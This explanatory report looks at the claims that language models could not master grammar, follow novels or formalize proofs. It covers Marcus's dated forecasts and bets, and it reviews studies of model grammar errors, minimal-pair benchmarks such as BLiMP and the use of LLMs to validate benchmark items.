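# Grammar, long stories and mathematical proof: what experts said language models could not do, and what the evidence shows

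## What did experts say language models could not do?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, run on language models. Linguists, cognitive scientists and mathematicians have named many things that such programs could not do, or would not do soon. Three that come up repeatedly are mastering the grammar of a language, following a novel and handling a mathematical proof. Some of the doubters expressed their doubts as tests, dated forecasts or bets, which other people can check.

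### How a language model works

A language model processes the sentence "The boy who found the wallets was honest" as a string of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the first six words, "The boy who found the wallets", it computes a probability for every token that might come next. "Was" might get 0.2, "were" 0.01 and "purple" almost nothing (the figures are invented). To write, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the string, and repeats the process with the longer string until it reaches a stopping point. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist at New York University who originally framed the proof challenge described below, explains this loop plainly in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023).

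The same numbers yield a probability for a whole sentence. One multiplies the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which shrinks with every added word. A long sentence therefore usually scores below a short one, even if it is well formed, and a fair comparison needs two nearly identical sentences. "The boy who found the wallets were honest" and the correct version, with "was", have the same probabilities for their first six words. If "honest" is equally likely after either verb, the correct sentence is twenty times as probable, because "was" is twenty times as likely as "were" after those six words.

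The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. By Davis's figures, the systems of early 2023 had between a billion and a trillion of them. Developers train the model by running it over a vast body of text, measuring how far its predictions miss the actual next words, and gradually adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody enters a rule that the verb must agree with "boy" rather than the nearer "wallets". Davis stresses that the design contains no knowledge of any particular language or of the world. Any such knowledge in a model is there because it helped with prediction, and much of the experts' doubt starts from this fact.

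A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. This limit hardly matters for a single sentence, but it used to prevent models from taking in a whole novel of a hundred thousand words. In January 2023, Davis wrote that systems kept track of only the last several hundred or several thousand words. Developers have since built models whose windows hold a whole novel, though a model with the full text in its window doesn't necessarily use it well.

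Davis mentions that users could often improve a model's answers by adding "Let's think about this step by step" to the question. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working of this sort before answering. These models, of which OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) was an early one, came after most of the challenges below. When asked whether the boy kept the wallets, an ordinary model answers straight away. A reasoning model may first write that he was honest, that honest people return what they find, and that he therefore probably gave the wallets back. It then predicts an answer from text that includes those steps. The computation used to answer is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

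### The comprehension challenge of 2014

In a radio interview carried by WKNO (2014), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of systems that learn only from large amounts of data, made his best-known proposal, which was to ask a machine about an episode of the television series *Breaking Bad*. He was responding to a publicity stunt that June, when a chatbot named Eugene Goostman was reported to have passed the test that the mathematician Alan Turing devised in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The chatbot fooled a third of the judges by posing as a sarcastic thirteen-year-old from Odessa who dodged every question. Marcus called the exercise "kind of a gullibility test."

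Marcus had set out the idea in *The New Yorker*, and recalled its wording three years later in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*. The program would watch "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video" and answer questions about it, such as why the drug maker Walter White thought of having his partner killed. Evasive answers would get no credit. The column also covered books, but with a condition, which Vice's *Forget the Turing Test, We Need a Turing Championship* gives as "movies or books that haven't already been summarized on the web". That condition has since become more important, because a program that has read a summary can answer questions about a story it never followed. Researchers now speak of contamination when a model's training text includes test material or discussion of it.

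Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, took the example of a spy thriller so new that no study notes for it exist. A system that understood the book could tell which character leaked the secrets, why the hero flew to Moscow, and whether the director of the CIA was good or evil. To choose the test questions, Paritosh and Marcus proposed a game for three people. A reader and a judge both have the story, and a guesser has never seen it. In each round the reader or the guesser poses a question, both of them answer it, and the judge, who sees the answers without names, tries to pick out the real reader. The questions and answers then go up on a shared board, so the guesser keeps learning. Once the judge can do no better than chance, the board holds about as much as a person would get from reading the story, and its questions can serve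 as the test. This test is demanding and covers much more than the handful of plot questions in a school examination.

### What "beyond the literal text" means

The later reading tasks depend on a phrase that Marcus and Davis (2019) illustrate with an example. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*, they use a scene from a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Almanzo, aged nine, has found a wallet and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says with relief that the boy has not stolen any.

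Wilder never explains why Thompson slapped his pocket. A reader has to infer that Thompson believed the wallet was there until Almanzo spoke, that the question raised a doubt, that one can feel a wallet through cloth, and that people hurry to check when something valuable may be gone. These inferences are trivial for a person, but none of them is in the text. Marcus and Davis find the same thing in a newspaper notice of what would have been Ella Fitzgerald's hundredth birthday. The instrument that a fellow musician played is named in the notice, but to work out whether Fitzgerald was alive in 1960, a reader needs arithmetic and the knowledge that people stay alive between birth and death.

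In November 2018 they gave the wallet story to a leading question-answering model, with four easy questions. It correctly identified the amount of money and the owner. But when asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and it wrongly named Thompson as the finder.

### Five tasks for 2029

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus's reply the next day, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, predicted that AI would still be unable to do five things in 2029: explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description, or convert mathematical proofs into a form for checking. Marcus ordered the tasks from the easiest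 for most people to those that take great expertise.

Two of the five tasks are most relevant to this report. One is to "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations", and Marcus adds that going beyond the literal text will be key. The other is to convert "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature", written in ordinary mathematical prose, into a form that a computer can verify.

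Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not manage three of the five tasks, and specified in June 2024 that a single system would have to do all three. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported within days of the offer that other backers had raised the stake fivefold and that Musk had not replied. It also credits Davis with helping to compile the list, which grew out of a text that Davis and Marcus had written for someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus.

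### The ten-task bet of December 2024

In April 2024, Musk made a bolder forecast, that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* (Marcus, 2024) answered with a longer list of tasks, from making breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen to making Nobel-level discoveries. On 30 December 2024, Marcus finally found someone willing to bet, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage drew on both earlier lists and dropped every task that needs a body.

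Ten tasks remained. Four are things one might expect ordinary adults to do: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn to play an unfamiliar video game within hours. Two call for a professional: writing legal briefs without citing imaginary cases, and writing the 10,000 lines of code. The last four are at the limit of what the most capable people do: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel, and converting proofs.

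If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Purely as a money bet, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. A panel of judges decides whether each task could be done with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system. A system may be tailored somewhat to a task, but ten wholly separate systems would not count.

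The task about novels has stricter terms than it did in 2022. The novels must be new and mainstream, the system may not read reviews, and it must make only the inferences "that would be clear to ordinary people", which avoids disputes over literary interpretation. When a reader asked about films that leave viewers themselves divided, one of the two bettors replied, under Marcus and Brundage's announcement, that a great answer might be "hard to say", with considerations on each side. Another reader objected that the terms don't require repeated success, so one lucky success among many attempts might pass. The word "reliably" gives some protection against this in the task about novels, but nobody has specified a success rate.

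### The proof task and its amendment

Mathematicians write proofs in prose mixed with symbols, and they leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof spells out every step in a strict language, such as Lean's or Isabelle's, and a program called a proof assistant checks each one. Translating mathematical prose into such a language is called formalization.

A proof assistant can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement is the one the mathematician meant. Davis's 2023 paper discusses one correct and one incorrect translation of word problems by language models. In the first problem, the girls at a school line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the problem is to find how many would be left over in rows of four. Given the problem and its answer, Google's model PaLM correctly translated it into the statement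 that if a whole number n leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8, it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. In the second, two people meet halfway between their starting points and walk 5 units up to join a third. OpenAI's Codex translated this as the claim that the distances from the two starting points to the third person add up to 5, when they actually add up to about 34. The researchers who ran the experiment had marked this translation as correct, and Davis caught the error.

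Davis's paper, written some months after the 2022 list, suggests why the list chose conversion as the hard task, when finding proofs looks harder. Davis thought a machine might construct formal proofs without any common sense, just as chess programs play superbly although no program of the time could reliably discuss an article in a chess journal. Davis conjectured, "with much less confidence", that reading a proof written by a human draws on the background understanding that the models lacked, and added that writing readable proofs might well be easier than reading them.

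The word "arbitrary" soon proved to be a problem. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician interviewed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, raised concerns about how the challenge was set up. Marcus and Brundage then added a footnote to the bet, based on a discussion between Litt and Davis, who they say originally framed the task. Under the amendment, the judges would use only proofs that rest on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that lead back to such libraries within a set number of extra pages, which Marcus and Brundage left unspecified. The test would consist of 20 such papers from different areas, and passing would require success on all 20.

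The amendment's restriction on sources makes the task fairer, and Marcus and Brundage present it as a softening. A research paper may quote a dozen earlier theorems in a line each, and if nobody has formalized those, a system must formalize hundreds of pages of other people's work before it reaches the proof in question. The pass mark is still severe. On Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a public prediction market on the 2022 version, the creator would accept success on 75% of newly posted mathematical proofs. A system with that success rate, independent from paper to paper, would get 20 out of 20 about once in 300 tries. It would need a success rate near 97% to have an even chance.

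### What would refute each claim

People arguing over whether the sceptics were wrong about AI often mix up claims about what it can't do in principle, forecasts with a date, and tests of present systems.

To claim a limit in principle is to claim that systems of a certain kind can never do a thing, however large they grow. One clear success would refute such a claim, and no number of failures could prove it. Marcus and Davis make no such claim about machines in general. In 2019 they wrote of flexible reading, "We don't think this is impossible". The letter to Musk contains a narrower claim about method, that AI would have to "move past a heavy dependence on current techniques like deep learning". Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, and language models are a product of it. If a language model with nothing added passed the tasks, that would count against both the dated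 forecast and the claim about method. If a language model coupled to a proof assistant passed them, the forecast would still fail, but Marcus could argue that deep learning alone had not been enough.

The 2022 list and Marcus's side of the bet are forecasts with dates. A model's failure in 2023 is weak evidence for a prediction about 2029, but if a model reliably succeeds at a task before the deadline, that refutes the list's prediction about that task. Marcus could still win the bet, even if AI succeeded at two of the five tasks, or seven of the ten. The creator of the Manifold market notes that "in 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year and chooses the end. Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, has the same deadline. In *25 Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) also predicted that no single system would solve more than four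 of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

The comprehension challenge of 2014 tested the systems of the time and set a goal for later ones. It had no deadline, and in 2017 Marcus wrote that nobody knew when machines would meet it. Reports of a particular model's errors also describe the systems of their time, so they remain true but become out of date when a later model succeeds. In January 2023, for example, Davis asked ChatGPT to sketch a proof of Fermat's little theorem, which states that if p is prime, aᵖ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. ChatGPT stated the theorem correctly and set up a sensible argument by induction, showing the case a = 1 and then trying to get from each number to the next. But it assumed without justification that a − 1 is divisible by p, and it ended with a different statement from the one it needed.

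None of Marcus's lists includes grammar. Doubts about grammar came from linguists, above all Noam Chomsky, who argued in the 1950s that a sentence's probability is no guide to whether it is grammatical, and who criticized ChatGPT in 2023. The claim to test is that prediction cannot give a program command of grammar. The evidence is the sentences models write, the probabilities they give to sentence pairs like the two about the honest boy, and their answers when asked whether a sentence is correct. For stories, the claim is Marcus's, that AI cannot read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text. A model can fail at this because the book is too long or because it misses what the author left unsaid. For proof, the claim is that AI cannot turn arbitrary published proofs into checkable form. Two related doubts are whether a model can write a valid proof at all and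 whether it can prove something nobody has proved before.

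## Do language models write grammatical sentences?

The simplest way to test a model's grammar is to have readers mark the mistakes in its writing. By 2023, models made no more grammatical errors in English than people do. They make more mistakes in languages with less training text, such as Latvian and Bengali. Error-free text is also weaker evidence of grammatical ability than it seems, because writers can avoid constructions they would get wrong.

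### What readers marked in GPT-3's English

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, ran a large early test of this kind, called Scarecrow. Untrained readers could by then no longer reliably tell text by GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, from a person's, so Dou and colleagues trained crowd workers to look for specific faults. They gave a model the first sentence of a news article from January 2020 and had it continue with a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. The models were GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Grover (the same size and design as GPT-2 XL, but trained on news) and GPT-3 (175 billion). For comparison, the workers also read the journalists' continuations. Ten workers read each paragraph without knowing its origin, highlighted every fault they noticed and assigned each fault one of ten labels. In total,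 the workers produced 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs, with more than 41,000 highlighted passages.

One of the labels, "grammar and usage", covered missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words, which is broader than what a linguist means by grammar. In an example from the training material, a student explains the "positive emoticons" in cats. The word should be "emotions", but the sentence is well formed. Dou and colleagues chose not to divide the label further because large models made fewer errors of syntax and word choice. Their totals therefore don't show how many marks concern agreement or word order.

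Dou and colleagues mainly measured the share of a text's tokens that readers had highlighted under a label. By that measure, larger models did better on grammar and usage only up to the size of GPT-2 XL and Grover. GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many parameters, did no better than those two, and the journalists' paragraphs still had fewer such errors. Dou and colleagues also counted the highlighted passages, whatever their length, and on that count grammar and usage errors kept falling through GPT-3. GPT-3 made fewer errors than the smaller models, but readers highlighted longer stretches of text for each one.

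The absolute numbers were already low. In a typical sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each read by ten people, readers marked grammar or usage errors about 126 times, or once for every four readings of a paragraph. Dou and colleagues left the mildest grammar marks out of their analysis because readers often disagreed about them.

### The same model at different settings

GPT-3's error rate also depended heavily on how the program picked tokens from the model's probabilities. Dou and colleagues varied three settings:

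- Temperature, written t, sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The program raises each one to the power 1/t and rescales them so that they add up to 1. In the example of the honest boy, "was" is twenty times as likely as "were" at a temperature of 1, and four hundred times as likely at 0.5. At 0 the program always takes the most probable token.
- Top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p, which rules out the very unlikely ones.
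- A frequency penalty lowers a token's score each time the token has already appeared, which discourages repetition.

The comparison between models used a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.96 and no penalty. Changing only these settings changed how many errors readers marked in GPT-3's text. When GPT-3 always took the most probable token, still with no penalty, readers marked more errors of all kinds than in text from GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. With the full penalty added, they marked about as few as in the journalists' paragraphs.

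At that best setting, readers marked more grammar and usage errors in the journalists' text than in GPT-3's. But many of these marks were false alarms. One member of the team reread 160 marked errors of all kinds, and from this Dou and colleagues estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were justified, compared with 9% of those on the journalists'. If that one person's judgments are reliable, the journalists still wrote better paragraphs overall. The plateau in grammar comes from one group of settings, so it is poor evidence of a limit on what GPT-3 could write.

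### English after GPT-3

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviews 44 studies that compare text by models with text by people. It reports that English text from models contains fewer grammatical errors than human text, but cites only one study for this, from 2023. Twenty-five of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 40 looked at English. Most of the findings concern style. Models use more nouns and a smaller vocabulary than people, repeat themselves more, and vary the length of their sentences less. Several of the studies set out to build detectors of machine text, and these relied mostly on word choice and sentence patterns rather than mistakes.

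*JuICE* (2026) tested newer models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3) on stories, ideas and advice of up to 400 words. Two native speakers marked each response for language errors and cultural errors, such as a coffee shop in a story set in Bangladesh, where a local reader would expect a tea stall. American readers found relatively few language errors in the English responses about the United States, and about 70% of what they marked concerned cultural fit or tone. However, another model had corrected the grammar of every response before the readers saw it, so the test can't show how many grammatical errors the three models made unaided.

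No one seems to have counted the errors that readers mark in text by the strongest models of late 2026. Judging by the models' general progress, it would be very surprising if they wrote worse English than GPT-3.5.

### Languages with less training text

In *Large Language Model (LLM) Error Analysis for Languages of the Baltic States*, by the Latvian language technology company Tilde, professional linguists marked errors in Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian texts written by Gemma 3, Mistral Large, EuroLLM and Teuken. All four are open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model got ten writing tasks per language, including a recipe, an application for child benefit and the plot of the national epic. The linguists counted errors in grammar and punctuation, and badly chosen or invented words, as severe. They counted errors in style and capitalization, and phrasing borrowed from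 English, as moderate.

At the usual settings, half of the texts by EuroLLM and Teuken were useless. Tilde then switched these two models to beam search, which develops several probable versions of a text at once (here, three) and keeps the best. Some texts were still incoherent repetition. Tilde did not mark these, so the error rates for EuroLLM and Teuken cover only their better texts.

*Localizing AI* (Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis, 2025), a related study by Tilde researchers, gives figures for an earlier group of models. Native speakers with training in linguistics marked the models' answers to ten open questions. The table shows errors per 100 words. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

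| Model | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.44 | 2.48 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.08 | 5.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.67 | 11.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.98 | 18.51 |
| Lt-Llama 2 13B (adapted to Lithuanian) | 0.98 | not tested |

Llama 3.1, at the bottom of this range, got nearly one Latvian word in five wrong. It also produced about four words per hundred that don't exist in the language. The samples are small (GPT-4o's Lithuanian figure comes from 11 errors in 320 words), and the researchers ran the open models in a compressed form, which harmed Llama more than Gemma on other tasks. But the gaps between the models are too wide for these limitations to explain them entirely.

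In the study, models' ability to write correctly did not always match their other abilities. Gemma 2 27B answered 91% of multiple-choice questions about Latvian passages correctly, close to its 94% in English, but made six errors per hundred words when writing Latvian. Lt-Llama 2 13B wrote Lithuanian with the fewest errors of any model, but got only four of the ten questions right.

The likeliest cause of the errors is a shortage of text. By the account of Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, about half of EuroLLM's training data is English, and the smaller European languages together get 9%. For their own model, TildeOpen, they repeated scarce texts up to 2.5 times and gave the languages equal exposure at the start and end of training. Two professional editors per language then marked its output. In Latvian they found fewer than one error per 100 words for TildeOpen,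 three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Gemma 2. In Estonian, TildeOpen's rate was a little higher, but still almost half of EuroLLM's and less than a third of Gemma 2's. Tilde was testing its own product here, and TildeOpen differs from its rivals in more than its mix of languages. But if Latvian were simply too intricate for a language model, rebalancing the data should not have helped this much. (Gemma 2's Latvian rate is also well above the 5.98 in the table. The two studies defined errors differently, so their rates shouldn't be compared with each other.)

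Newer models also make more errors in Bengali than in English. *JuICE* tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 on 150 requests about life in Bangladesh in English and 150 in Bengali. The English answers had 815 confirmed errors of all kinds, and the Bengali answers had 1,734. Of the errors that Bangladeshi readers found in the Bengali text, 59.9% were language mistakes that remained after automatic correction, such as wrong grammar, misspellings and misused words.

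The problem is difficult even to measure in languages with still less text. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) covers languages including Acehnese and Minangkabau, both spoken in Sumatra. Models wrote sentences using a supplied dictionary, and people scored the sentences for fluency. Some valid dictionary words lowered the scores in Javanese and Vietnamese because they were unfamiliar to the readers. In several of the languages with less text, a language model tended to give the same output higher scores than the human readers did. Reports of fluency in small languages are therefore probably too favourable when a model did the scoring.

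### What a writer can avoid

A learner of English who is unsure about "The boy who found the wallets was honest" can instead write "A boy found the wallets. He was honest." The second version has no plural noun between the subject and its verb that could lead the learner to write "were" by mistake. A teacher who counts errors will find none, but won't learn whether the learner can handle the longer sentence.

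The same thing in symbols: the number of errors per sentence is roughly

f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + f₃e₃ + …

where each f is how often the writer uses a certain construction and each e is how often it goes wrong. A low total can come from a low e, which is competence, or from a low f, which is avoidance. Suppose that people use some construction once in 1,000 sentences, and that a model gets it wrong half the time. If the model uses it as often as people do, 5,000 sentences will contain two or three errors, which are easy to overlook. If it uses the construction a tenth as often, nearly four samples in five will contain no such error at all. The model needs no strategy for this to happen. A program that favours probable tokens will tend to favour common constructions, and the more so at low temperatures.

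Models write within a narrower range than people. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave models the headlines and first three words of New York Times articles and had them write the opening paragraphs. They ran these paragraphs and the originals through the English Resource Grammar, a program that linguists built by hand to assign a structure to every well-formed English sentence and reject the rest. It could analyse 98.5% of GPT-4o's sentences but only 94.8% of the journalists' sentences from 2025, even though GPT-4o's were longer on average. Some of the journalists' sentences made the program run out of time or memory, and others contain constructions that its builders may not have covered well, so the result doesn't show that one newspaper sentence in twenty is ungrammatical.

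To measure variety, Gude and colleagues borrowed an index that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of one type of construction. A writer who used four constructions equally often would score 1.39, and one who used the first 97% of the time and the others 1% each would score 0.17. The journalists scored higher than every model, and the newer models scored lower than those of 2023. Only 1% of GPT-4o's sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 32% of the journalists', and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. Terčon and Dobrovoljc mention a similar finding, that models keep to subject-verb-object word order more consistently than people do in both English and Spanish.

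A model that uses a narrow range of constructions may be unable to produce the rarer ones, or may just seldom use them. Gude and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions and avoid false statements has also made them avoid specifics such as names, dates and quotations, which changes their syntax too. The researchers' own instructions may have contributed, because they asked the newer models for "one paragraph of several sentences", which discourages fragments, whereas the models of 2023 had just continued the text.

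To tell these apart, a tester has to choose which construction to test, for instance by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a correct and an incorrect version of the same sentence. A tester can also ask the model whether a sentence is correct, but a model that writes well may still answer badly. In *M-GATE* (2026), models that translated competently did little better than chance at judging sentences.

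## Do models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones?

Language models usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a version of it with a single grammatical error. By 2019, models did this about as well as people for agreement between subject and verb. They did worse on rules such as which person "himself" can refer to. Linguists still disagree about what these results prove, because a sentence's probability depends on much more than its grammar.

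### How the test works

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not, like the two about the honest boy. The tester doesn't ask the model anything, but compares the probabilities that it gives to the two sentences. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so testers take the logarithm of a sentence's probability, which turns the product into a sum:

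log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The surprisal of a single token is the same logarithm with its sign reversed, −log₂ P, measured in bits. Less probable tokens have higher surprisal. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter has a surprisal of 2 bits.

Suppose a model is tested on "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the ungrammatical version with "is". After "The keys to the cabinet", it gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" a probability of 0.05 (the figures are invented). The surprisal of "are" is 1.74 bits, and that of "is" is 4.32. If the words after the verb are equally likely in both versions, the correct sentence has a total surprisal 2.58 bits lower, which makes it six times as probable, so the model gets this pair right. A smaller difference would count just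 as much, because the test score is the percentage of pairs in which the acceptable sentence is more probable. Guessing would give 50%.

### Agreement

In the sentence about the keys, "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. A program that just matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "is". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used attractors to test whether a neural network learns the structure of a sentence or relies on such shortcuts. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text word by word, updating a summary as it goes. It was a leading design for language models before the transformer, which GPT and its rivals use, replaced it.

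Linzen and colleagues first trained a small LSTM solely to read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of about 1.2 million test sentences, but most sentences were easy because the subject was right next to the verb or agreed with the nouns in between. Even a network that was given only the nouns was wrong less than 5% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor (a noun that differs in number from the subject), the LSTM's error rate rose to about 6%, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%.

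A second LSTM learned only to predict the next word, as a language model does. It did worse than chance on the harder sentences. One of the best large language models of the time made more than five times as many mistakes on them as the specially trained network. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement, and that models would need direct training in grammar.

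Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues contradicted this conclusion about two years later. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018), they ran the same test and found that LSTMs do learn agreement over long distances if they have enough capacity.

### Sixty-seven contrasts

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) extended the method beyond agreement to most of the contrasts in syntax textbooks with *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. They wrote templates for 67 contrasts, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words to make 1,000 pairs for each. The contrasts fall under 12 headings. The table gives one example pair for each of seven headings, with the percentage of pairs under that heading that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, got right. The last column shows how often a single human judge chose the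 intended sentence.

| Heading | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | 80.1 | 87.3 |
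| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |

Binding is the relation between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. "Himself" has to refer to someone in its own clause, where the only candidate is Lori. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. In the example, "which" has moved without "bikes".

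Overall, GPT-2 got 81.5% of the pairs right. A model that only counts how often sequences of up to five words occur got 61.2%, so these counts are enough to answer some pairs correctly, but far from all of them.

The human figure of 88.6% is the accuracy of individual crowd workers, who earned 25 cents for spending a minute or two judging five pairs. When Warstadt and colleagues took the majority vote of 20 workers, it matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time. A model that "matches people" on BLiMP has therefore matched one person working quickly, and could still score considerably higher.

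Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, criticize BLiMP's template-generated sentences for having little variety of structure and often implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues themselves mention one odd example, "Sam ran around some glaciers", but reply that both sentences of a pair are equally odd, so the oddness can't explain a difference between them. This answers the complaint about meaning but not the one about variety, because a thousand pairs from one template still test only one sentence pattern.

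### What 337 articles found

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on what transformers know about syntax. Twenty-five of the articles gave BLiMP scores. In seven of the eleven categories it compares, the best model was at or above the human level. The models averaged 72%, which is lower than GPT-2's score because the articles cover many small and weak models.

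The categories differed much as they had for GPT-2. The median model got more than 85% of the pairs right in every kind of agreement. The median was below 75% in binding, argument structure, negative polarity, quantifiers, islands, and control and raising (which cover verbs and adjectives that take an infinitive). Graichen and colleagues describe this second group as involving both syntax and meaning. To recognize that "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is wrong, a model has to work out which clause each name belongs to and who "himself" could refer to. Agreement, by contrast, shows in the form of the words, and nearly every sentence in the training text contains an example. Islands are probably hard for another reason. Writers hardly ever produce "Which is John fixing bikes?", but the same is true of millions of grammatical sentences, so its absence from the training text gives a model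 little evidence that it is ungrammatical.

Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, which suggests a general ability more than a collection of separate tricks. Larger models and models with more training data scored higher. Outside BLiMP, the review gathered 1,557 accuracy scores covering 113 languages. It sorted the languages into five levels by how much digital text and software exists for them, and accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each level. This is similar to the gap between English and Latvian writing.

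The review is a poor guide to current models. Thirty percent of its results concern Google's 2018 model BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words rather than continue a text. BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Researchers rely on older and open models partly because the test requires a model's probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest models often keep private. The evidence is also mostly about English, the only language tested in more than two-thirds of the articles.

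### Who checks the pairs

Benchmark builders have to confirm that native speakers agree with the intended answers. This is slow and expensive, especially for languages with few speakers, so they are tempted to have a language model do it. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 human judgments each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna check every pair.

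The three models agreed with the human majority on which sentence was better in about 94 to 95% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the check is meant to find pairs whose intended answer people reject, and the models caught between 9 and 20% of those, while a single human judge caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs in English, so these detection rates are rough.

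The models' false alarms did more harm. Tang and Qu tested ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters on the pairs whose answer people supported. The models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs that the main checking model had flagged as doubtful than on the pairs it had accepted. Deleting every flagged pair would raise the average score by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred "copinages" to the English borrowing "plugs", but most of the checking models flagged the pair and only two of the ten models got it right. Models probably share such preferences because they learn from similar text.

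The effect appeared again in Dutch, where the flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder. Pairs on which a human judge disagreed were also harder for models, though the difference was smaller in most comparisons. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the problem weakens claims about how close models are to mastery, not comparisons between them. BLiMP avoids this problem because people checked a sample from every set, but newer tests may have it. Tang and Qu advise builders to send flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

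### Rare constructions: form before meaning

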